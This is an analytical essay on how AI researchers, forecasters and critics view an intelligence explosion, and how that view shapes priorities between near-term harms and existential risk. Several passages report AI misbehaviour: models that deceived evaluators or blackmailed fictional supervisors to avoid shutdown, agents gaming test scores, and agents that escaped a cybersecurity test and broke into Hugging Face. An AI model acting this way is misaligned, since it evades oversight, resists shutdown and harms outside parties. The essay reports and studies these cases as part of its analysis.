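In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts gave researchers an argument much like Good's, without naming him or using Vinge's word "singularity". The argument is that once AI does almost all research and development, each advance in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. In less than five years, this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast. AI Impacts asked the researchers, "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?"

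In 2023, 299 people answered it.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

Fifty-three per cent of respondents thought the argument had at least about an even chance of being right, but only 29 per cent called it likely. The margin of error for a random sample of this size is about six points either way, so the survey can't show whether most researchers would give the argument at least about an even chance.

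Opinion hardly changed in seven years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compared the survey rounds of 2016, 2022 and 2023, in which 232, 386 and 299 people answered this question. In each round, a majority chose "about even chance" or higher. Other respondents, chosen at random, instead answered one of two related questions on the assumption that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

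| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Technology improves dramatically faster, for example tenfold, within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Machines are vastly better than people at all professions within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

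The first two rows may look inconsistent, but the argument is only that the loop "could" have this effect, and its time frame is nearly five years. A researcher might accept that and still doubt that it will happen within two years. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect a rapid acceleration but gave it a substantial probability.

The last two rows are weaker evidence about superintelligence than they seem, because AI Impacts counted a machine as "vastly better" if it was either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. A machine that was only as capable as a good accountant would therefore count as "vastly better" at accounting if it cost a hundredth as much.

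### Earlier dates, unchanged odds

The same researchers changed their minds considerably about when human-level AI would arrive. AI Impacts combines their answers to forecast the year by which there is an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The forecast was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey, and 2047 in the 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

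The median answers about an intelligence explosion did not change between 2022 and 2023. Researchers apparently took the new systems as a reason to expect human-level AI sooner, but not as a reason to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards. That view is defensible, because a capable chatbot supports Chalmers's first premise much more than his third. A small shift could still have gone unnoticed, because the answers to the main question were grouped in bands twenty percentage points wide.

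The dates depend heavily on how AI Impacts asks for them. In 2023, people asked to name the year in which the chance would reach 50 per cent gave answers that combined to a date 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years produced a date 34 years away. The forecast for machines being able to do every occupation was 2116, about seventy years later than the forecast for every task. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two forecasts should nearly coincide, and Grace and colleagues do not know why they don't.

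AI Impacts fielded the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10 per cent. They removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The forecasts again moved closer, to 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation. Portfolio.hu does not report any answers on the intelligence explosion.

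Respondents' median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent. Yet they split evenly, at 34 per cent each, over whether faster or slower progress would make them more optimistic. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

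The 2024 answers were almost two years old when they appeared, and they predate nearly all the evidence that AI speeds up AI research. The organisers also think the sample probably includes too few people from frontier companies, who have the most direct knowledge of automated research. Those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey.

Critics have worried more about the opposite bias, that people already alarmed about AI are more likely to respond. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. She also found that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment,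 the same as respondents overall. This is good support for the extinction figure but less direct support for the figures on an intelligence explosion, because Grace did not report the same comparison for them.

### Twenty-five interviews

Questionnaires seldom show why people hold their views. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

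Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 of the 25 raised technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 must have had such doubts and still been seriously concerned about automated research.

Their reasons explain how they could hold both views. In eighteen interviews, researchers described automated research as a risk that amplifies others, and one said that it "just speeds up other threat models". In seventeen, they feared that regulation and human understanding would fall behind. These dangers require only that progress be faster than institutions can handle, which would take much less than a runaway. Six researchers also worried that whoever automated research first would gain power nobody else could match.

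Seventeen researchers described roughly the same route to automation, in which AI would first make human programmers faster, then handle parts of a research project under direction, and finally run whole projects. Most of those at frontier companies thought steady improvement of existing methods would be enough to get there, while academics more often expected obstacles that would need a conceptual breakthrough.

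There were exceptions on both sides. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, which he pictured as a huge search through the settings that affect how a model trains and runs. A researcher at a frontier company thought data might determine how far self-improvement could go. Another expected gradual change and objected to treating self-improvement as something that does not exist yet but that somebody will one day get working.

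Researchers cited computing power as a constraint in eleven interviews, more than any other, and data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. A PhD student argued that a few ideas account for most of the value in research, whereas models tend to learn what is typical of their data. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out the exceptional ideas in advance.

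Two others thought AI could easily produce plenty of ideas but would have trouble rejecting the bad ones. A company researcher proposed a threshold based on the same skill, saying that human time will no longer limit progress once a model can evaluate and rank its own answers. Self-training experiments give this some support, since models improve when something can reliably check their answers and often get worse otherwise.

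### Why companies and universities differ

The interviewees explained the divide in several ways, and company researchers emphasised experience. One recalled seeing, every two years, how far the systems had come and how many of the earlier arguments about their limits "just turned out to be false". That experience is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what AI will never do, but a weaker reason to expect runaway self-improvement, because rapid progress by human researchers with growing budgets would have refuted the same arguments.

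Self-selection could produce the divide even if nobody had learned anything from working at a company. Some interviewees said "deep believers" in academia often leave for frontier companies, which makes people at the companies more convinced on average and those at universities more sceptical.

Sceptical interviewees pointed to financial incentives, since companies answer to investors and gain by exaggerating what their systems will do. This explains public announcements better than what researchers said anonymously in interviews. But employees who own shares in their company may sincerely believe claims that raise the share price.

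Academics have their own incentives. A PhD student said that someone who raised these ideas at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought academics feared losing funding. A professor said scepticism was part of academic culture, where people take a lack of criticism as a sign of ignorance. Managers at the companies, by contrast, encouraged staff to discuss recursive improvement.

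The AI Impacts results suggest that embarrassment affects what researchers say in public more than what they think. The respondents were anonymous and had all published at academic venues, and about half gave the explosion argument at least even odds of being right. The results also support another PhD student's remark that most AI researchers do not think about the problem at all, since only about a tenth of the 2023 respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

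Geography may matter too. A Chinese professor told Field and colleagues that people in China generally consider an intelligence explosion impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies just want to use AI to make money. Interviewees with German and British connections described similar scepticism. Yet in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI eleven years earlier than the rest. Both findings could be right, since a person can expect human-level AI soon without expecting an intelligence explosion. However, the interview evidence comes from only a few people.

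Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and about one in seven agreed to take part. They found seven of the 25 participants through publications on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through workshops on related work, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. This was not a random sample, so two dismissals in 25 interviews can't show how rare dismissal is among AI researchers in general.

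Field also worked alone in developing the interview categories, so nobody tested whether a second reader would have sorted the answers the same way. Anthropic's Claude classified each interview for the charts that compare companies with universities, although Anthropic staff were among the participants. The comparison involves seven current company researchers and nine academics, so reclassifying two or three people could noticeably change it.

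### Panels and forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, defines expertise more broadly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's standing panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists, who answer questions every month. The institute compares their forecasts with the public's.

Members of the panel disagree with the heads of frontier companies and with one another. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the panel's early results, reports that industry leaders predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, while the median expert expected much slower progress. The most optimistic quarter of the panel gave an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and the least optimistic quarter gave 30 per cent.

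The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 were more cautious still. They expected AI to have an even chance of being able to solve long-standing mathematical problems of this kind in 27 years. If mathematicians confirm even one of the Millennium Prize proofs credited to AI in 2026, that forecast was more than twenty years too late. Such an error would weaken any argument that relies on these researchers' caution, though it wouldn't show that they are wrong about an intelligence explosion.

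Wladawsky-Berger also repeats the mistaken claim that the panel gave a "23% chance" of rapid progress by 2030. The institute had asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most closely resembled its "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23 per cent. A panellist certain that progress would be slow might still give that answer if they expected about a quarter of their colleagues to judge the same events differently. The institute changed the wording of its report after a reader discussing *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, pointed out the mistake.

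The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the panel's forecasts from spring 2026. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, expected it in 2047. To meet the demanding definition of AGI, AI would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

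Respondents also forecast when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. When the survey opened in April, AI could already do this for tasks of an hour and a half, about 2.4 doublings short of eight hours. If each doubling took 131 days, the pace METR had measured since 2023 for tasks with a 50 per cent success rate, AI would reach eight hours around March 2027. The median expert therefore expected progress to slow sharply, whereas in a runaway it would speed up.

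Few forecasters have addressed a runaway directly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 survey in which experts and superforecasters gave an 8 to 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power adjusted for how efficiently software uses it) would triple by 2029. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028. The two forecasts are compatible, because an AI system could build its successor without working any faster than people do now.

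The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which automated research turns roughly human-level AI into superintelligence within a year. That December, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, in large part because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In August 2026, the group moved its dates slightly earlier again. METR's report on Anthropic, published three months later, is directly relevant to the assumption about research speedup behind the later dates forecast in December 2025.

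The companies' dates are much earlier than the panel's. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), frontier companies expect that between 2027 and 2028 AI will be able to develop its successors with no human direction or review. The panel's date of 2050 is for AI that surpasses leading professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, not only AI development, which explains some of the gap.

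### Evidence, definitions or institutions

Some of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion also comes from differing definitions. AI Impacts asked about a tenfold rise in the pace of all technological progress, while Chan and colleagues mean years of progress in AI alone compressed into months. A researcher who thinks software will advance much faster while drug trials and factories take as long as ever could consistently expect the second but not the first.

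Field and colleagues made the idea even harder to accept in one version of their question, which described explosive growth "beyond our comprehension". This combines the intelligence explosion with the event-horizon claim. Someone who expected machines to improve one another rapidly, but thought people would understand the results, would have had to reject part of the description. But the wording cannot easily explain the divide between companies and universities, because the interviewers worked from the same questions with both groups.

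Familiarity with the arguments may explain part of the divide. In a separate survey published in 2025, Field asked 111 AI experts why they disagreed about existential risk. Their answers fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that they may not be able to control. Although 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. This could be because learning the arguments makes people more worried, or because people who already find the risk implausible have little reason to learn them.

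The influence of institutions on researchers' views is hard to separate from that of evidence, because where researchers work determines what evidence they can see. Of the twenty interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected companies to reserve for internal use any models that could substantially speed up AI research, and only four expected public release. If companies did keep them internal, academics would judge progress by weaker models than those their colleagues in industry use every day. This happened on a small scale in 2026, when public models seemed to be improving at a steady rate while Anthropic's unreleased models were improving faster.

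The interviewees also said what would change their minds. One company researcher was waiting for AI to handle 40-hour tasks, which he thought might take another five doublings. An industry researcher wanted to see models get better at judging research ideas, including in fields they had not trained on. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic results relevant to both. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview outperformed human researchers at a time horizon of 40 hours. In a test of AI research decisions, the same model beat people 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for 2025 Claude models. Anthropic ran these tests on its own model, so an academic could reasonably wait for independent replication.

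If academics were sceptical mainly because they feared for their reputations, their scepticism should fade as the subject becomes respectable. The subject shows signs of becoming respectable. ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, scheduled a workshop on recursive self-improvement for 2026. The September paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, of whom 13 list a university affiliation and only three list a frontier company. These affiliations show that academics can now discuss an intelligence explosion openly, but not that most of them expect one.

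METR's staff provide the closest thing to a test of whether inside evidence persuades outsiders. They did not work for Anthropic and had thought a large speed-up unlikely, but after seeing the company's data, most of those on the project accepted that there had been one. Self-selection into a company can't explain their change of mind. But they were judging whether AI was already speeding up research, while the academics in Field's interviews mostly doubted that AI could come up with the ideas needed to keep the process going.

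## How the view taken affects attitudes to near-term risks

Near-term risks are harms from AI that exists or is close, such as bias, job loss, cyberattack, misinformation and concentrated power. How much attention people think these harms deserve often depends on what they expect to come later. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traces the division between the near-term and long-term factions to the failure of the early predictions by Good's generation. Most researchers then turned to narrow, practical systems. Deep learning later strengthened both sides, because it produced systems that could already do harm and made the dramatic forecasts more plausible.

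### Present harms as early signs

People who expect an intelligence explosion seldom deny that AI does harm now, and they tend to treat some of today's failures as small versions of a much larger problem. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that companies are trying to build machines far smarter than all humans without knowing how to do so safely. TVW mentions reports of models that tried to deceive their evaluators, or to blackmail fictional supervisors about to shut them down. These simulations hurt nobody, but they worry people like Scher because a much more capable system might try the same thing and succeed.

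On this view the pace of AI progress comes first, because it determines how long people have to deal with everything else. For the same reason, some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed called automated research a risk that amplifies others. An employer, for example, can find and correct bias in a hiring system over several years, but only if the system stays much the same for that long.

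People who expect AI to improve itself do not always want it stopped. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) wrote that AI might soon be able to develop its own successor, which he thought would transform the economy and the wider world. He wrote that only hubris or insanity could lead anyone to think AI is free of risk, but also that building it is one of the best ways for humanity to advance.

Baum describes an ethical argument that leads some people to put the distant danger first. If all lives count equally, future lives count too, and there could be far more of them than there are people alive today. Even counting only the eight billion people now living, an action that lowered the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives on average. Few measures against biased software could match that. Baum points out that the principle of equality that condemns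 racial bias can therefore lead someone to neglect that bias.

### The charge of distraction

Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, argued the opposite in 2016. In a *New York Times* article that Baum quotes, she named the Singularity and complained that warnings about it had attracted millions of dollars and inspired many conferences. She called the warnings "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", such as discrimination built into software that judges people at work and in court.

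The best-known version followed in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, replied three days later in a statement published by Gebru's institute, DAIR (2023).

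They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media so that people can recognise it. But they objected that it addressed none of the harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also argued that phrases like "powerful digital minds" encourage people to blame the machine, when its builders are accountable. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and answer for what their products do. They denied that the technology follows a fixed path on which society can choose only its speed, arguing that companies were making decisions for profit and that regulation could change them.

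Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter promoted a story about AI that suited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. According to TVW, other sceptics fear that talk of doomsday will lead to rules that favour the largest companies over smaller competitors. LeCun considers capture and centralised control of AI the biggest danger, because people will receive all their information through AI.

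The point about accountability is the strongest part of this case, and it holds whether or not an intelligence explosion is coming. A company whose AI has damaged someone's property would rather discuss the machine's motives than its own precautions. The claim about commercial interests is a less convincing reason to dismiss the danger, because companies can profit from both alarm and reassurance. A warning makes a product sound powerful, while calling the danger science fiction can help a company avoid regulation. The 2023 letter also asked companies to stop training their best models, which would have cost them money.

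The charge that existential risk is a distraction rests on a claim about limited resources. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists these as talent, funding and attention, which existential risk supposedly takes away from people AI is already harming, and calls the result "deferred justice". This is a factual claim, and researchers have begun to test the part about attention.

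### AI as normal technology

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a different reason to put nearer risks first. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. Its methods may improve quickly, but it spreads slowly because organisations have to build products, change how people work and satisfy regulators. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying that recursive self-improvement, if it happened, would be no exception.

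If AI is normal in this sense, Narayanan and Kapoor think inequality, mass surveillance, job losses and the decline of the free press matter far more than an AI takeover. These harms arise when people and organisations use AI for their own ends. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system causes disaster by acting against its makers' intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that research might show the true risk to be zero. Similarly, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course to hit or it was not, and further measurements settled the matter. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no observation could show it to be zero.

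This is why they reject calculations like the one about eight million lives. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier journeys, but there is no comparable record for superintelligence, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. If the action reduced the risk only a thousandth as much as its supporters believed, it would save 8,000 people on average, and a measure against a present harm might do more good.

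Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that people would give a dangerous system much power. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before trusting it with anything more important.

They prefer a policy of resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open models. They use phishing to show the difference. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so restricting what a model writes would hamper honest users and might not stop criminals. Resilience relies instead on defences such as email filters and safer browsers, which work regardless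 of who or what wrote the message.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument but rejected their view of the dangers, concluding that AI's risks were not normal. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that their economic argument had never covered misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. The danger from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. Software that finds security flaws on a scale no person could match has been freely available for years, and defenders have used it to repair their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful, since for a time fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.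 They expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and want governments to pay for testing and repairs.

They oppose most restrictions on AI companies because they think these would have to become steadily harsher. Nuclear controls were somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, and they estimate that freely available models are at most a few months behind the leading ones. A government that wanted to preserve the gap would eventually have to control what researchers publish.

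A runaway would undermine this argument, because a gap of a few months matters little only while progress is fairly steady. If the leading company's progress became ten times as fast, a competitor four months behind would trail by more than three years of progress at the old pace. Narayanan acknowledges the general limitation in the outline of his July 2026 conference talk, Narayanan (2026), *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he calls the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". The next item in the outline is why he isn't losing sleep over recursive self-improvement.

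The essay *AI is not normal technology* objects that effects which are gradual at first may not stay gradual. It still accepts that the policy conclusions may be right, because it matters even more that defences keep up with attackers if AI is abnormal. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, adds that the case against drastic regulation does not extend to laws on deepfakes, lost jobs or environmental damage.

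### Steady progress without an explosion

Noah Smith, who considers Vinge possibly his favourite science fiction author, argued on Noahpinion in November 2026 that people spend too much time on the intelligence explosion. He agrees it would matter enormously, but thinks it will happen if it is possible. He thinks halving the pace of AI would only move it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, and that preventing it would take a complete halt. Smith quotes Vinge's argument from competition but is slightly more hopeful. He believes frightened governments could slow AI down, though he doesn't believe they could stop it.

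He also doubts that AI safety research could keep up once an intelligence explosion began. Superintelligent machines would be doing that research by then, so they would in effect decide their own goals.

Smith also argues that steady progress is already alarming enough. The leap in mathematics that Patel described took about three years, and people do not count it as an intelligence explosion. If progress continues at this rate, Smith expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years. Even smooth improvement in AI could cause many sudden local upheavals in the economy. Studies of electrification and computerised machinery have found that a technology often has little effect until it becomes worth adopting, and then changes an industry quickly.

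This is a good reason to prepare for disruption before economists settle the sign of *d*, but it does not show that the two futures are equally dangerous. At ten times the present pace, three years of progress would take less than four months. A legislature that meets every year could respond several times in three years, but perhaps not at all in four months. Steady progress also gives competitors time to copy one another, while runaway progress inside one company might give it power that nobody could check.

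Smith's claim about delay depends on what people do with the extra time. If hospitals and power companies needed three years from late 2026 to secure their systems, they would finish before an intelligence explosion in 2030 but not before one in 2028.

### Testing the distraction claim

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people worry less about AI's present harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

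Each participant was assigned to one of four groups. The first read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, the second read about immediate harms, the third about benefits, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' texts would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how much each would matter.

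The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not lower ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and showed no reliable change in the third. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing, and more likely to cause, immediate harms than existential ones.

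One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correcting for the large number of hypotheses, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment found a small rise of 0.11 points instead, which could easily have been chance. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

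Some readers have claimed more than these findings support. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the experiments and calls the distraction claim simply untrue. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

The experiments measured what individuals thought just after reading five headlines, so they can't show the effect of years of news coverage. More importantly, a person can rate every risk highly, but a foundation that spends a million dollars on one risk can't spend it on another, and a parliament has limited time for debate. Crawford complained about money and conferences, and *Mind the Gap!* about talent and funding. To test those claims, researchers would have to follow grants, jobs and bills over time,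 and compare them with what would probably have happened without the warnings.

Other evidence suggests that the public and governments may respond differently. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and misjudge exponential growth. Public concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Warnings about extinction that barely hold people's attention are unlikely to distract them much from other harms. Yet *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how societies assess risk, notes that existential risk reached the White House and 10 Downing Street before the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. If there was any distraction, it may have been among officials and donors, whom Hoes and Gilardi did not study.

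Lawmakers kept working on AI after the summit. Narayanan and Kapoor report that American state legislators introduced 700 AI-related bills in 2024, and that dozens passed. This is evidence against the idea that talk of doomsday paralysed them, but the total doesn't show how many of the bills dealt with present harms, or how many more legislators might have introduced without such talk.

### What the experts in one panel feared

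Experts who take catastrophe seriously might still neglect ordinary harms. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk. In three rounds between September and November 2025, the experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revised their answers, a process called the Delphi method.

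For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity if companies and governments took no new action.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
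|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition to develop AI quickly | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The list includes concerns from both camps. People who expect superintelligence fear dangerous capabilities, while Gebru and her co-authors accused the pause letter of ignoring harms including false information and concentrated power. Even assuming that companies and governments would take practical, affordable precautions, the experts still gave five risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. These were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, concentration of power, and inequality and unemployment.

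High average scores for both kinds of risk could come from different people. If half a panel scored dangerous capabilities at 5 and false information at 2, and the other half did the reverse, both risks would average 3.5, almost exactly what Saeri and colleagues found. They also asked each expert to choose three top concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, followed by concentration of power at 23.5 per cent and disinformation at 22.1 per cent. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 per cent, so there was some agreement but far from a consensus. Since the data are public, someone could check how often the same expert chose one risk of each kind.

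The probabilities warrant caution because experts rated only risks in their own fields, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risk are probably more worried than most. The definition of catastrophe also includes a very large financial loss, which is far less severe than extinction. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent for 2030.

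### Shared causes, and where the remedies conflict

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argue in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that it is a mistake to treat the two sets of concerns as separate. They say people worried about the distant future should care about present policy, because the research, rules and partnerships established now could shape what happens later. People concerned with present harms could use the other side's work on forecasting and emergency planning.

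Near-term and long-term risks also have overlapping causes. If a company wants good employees but trains a hiring system to pick people who resemble its past recruits, the system may reproduce old prejudices. An AI agent that raises its test score without doing the task has a similar fault, because its designers also rewarded something easy to measure instead of what they wanted. Competition makes both problems worse by leaving developers less time to find them.

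Some remedies would help with both near-term and long-term risks. *Mind the Gap!* pairs the transparency that critics of present harms want with safety researchers' efforts to understand how models work internally. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) suggests treating algorithmic bias and loss of control as points on one continuum, since in both cases people lose power over decisions that affect them. Baum proposes that researchers who care about AI's effects on society should unite against indifference to those effects, whether they worry more about the near term or the long term.

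The two sides agree on some policies but not on who should have powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor list policies that would help whatever happens, including reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. But they favour open models and many competing developers, because these prevent a few companies from gaining too much power. If an uncontrollable superintelligence were possible, the same openness would let more people build one. Narayanan and Kapoor admit the conflict and doubt that compromise can resolve it. They recommend pursuing openness cautiously and being ready to change course.

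### Two readings of the Hugging Face intrusion

The same event can support either set of priorities. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their cybersecurity test and together broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

Marcus and others saw a security failure, in which people started a risky test without adequate safeguards. Responding to such a failure requires no opinion about superintelligence. This reading supports stronger isolation, close monitoring of network traffic, and the principle of least privilege, under which a system gets access only to what its task requires. Companies like Hugging Face would also need better defences, because the next attacker might be a person. Under Gebru and her co-authors' principle of accountability, OpenAI should also answer for the damage,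 as the owner of any other dangerous equipment would.

People who fear a loss of control pay more attention to what the agents were trying to do. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Stronger isolation would close the route they found, but more capable agents might find another, as Vinge expected of his prisoner in the locked house. People with this view therefore favor finding out why the agents pursued the score in this way, and delaying more capable ones until developers can reliably prevent it. They also want controls on what companies do with models before release, since these agents did their damage during a test.

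The event is less surprising than it sounds, because breaking into systems is the model's task in a cybersecurity test. But it raises problems for two of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments. They expected early tests to expose bad behaviour before it could do much harm, and here the test itself harmed an outside company. They also predicted that agents trained to maximise a single score would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world, like a boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting points. The agents at OpenAI were effective enough to break into a company in pursuit of information about a score.

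More tests could show which reading explains more. If agents stop trying to get out once companies isolate them properly and state the limits clearly, the security reading is probably sufficient. If they keep trying, better security would still be necessary but wouldn't remove the cause. Both readings support some of the same precautions, so a company can repair its test environment before choosing between them.

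### Policies that presuppose an answer

A company threshold for automated research, such as Anthropic's, makes sense only if faster AI progress is dangerous in itself. People who expect an intelligence explosion would see it as an early warning, while those worried mainly about exploited workers or deepfakes would find it almost irrelevant, because AI can cause those harms at any pace.

People who accept the purpose of such a threshold can still object to how it works. The company chooses the measure, holds most of the data, and has reasons to prefer one result to another. METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic reduced this problem but did not remove it. A threshold also does little if crossing it only triggers precautions the company could have taken earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor would regulate how people use AI more than how companies develop it, though they make an exception for transparency.

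Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The other two steps depend on rivals, and the proposals by Chan and colleagues for slowing an intelligence explosion depend on governments.

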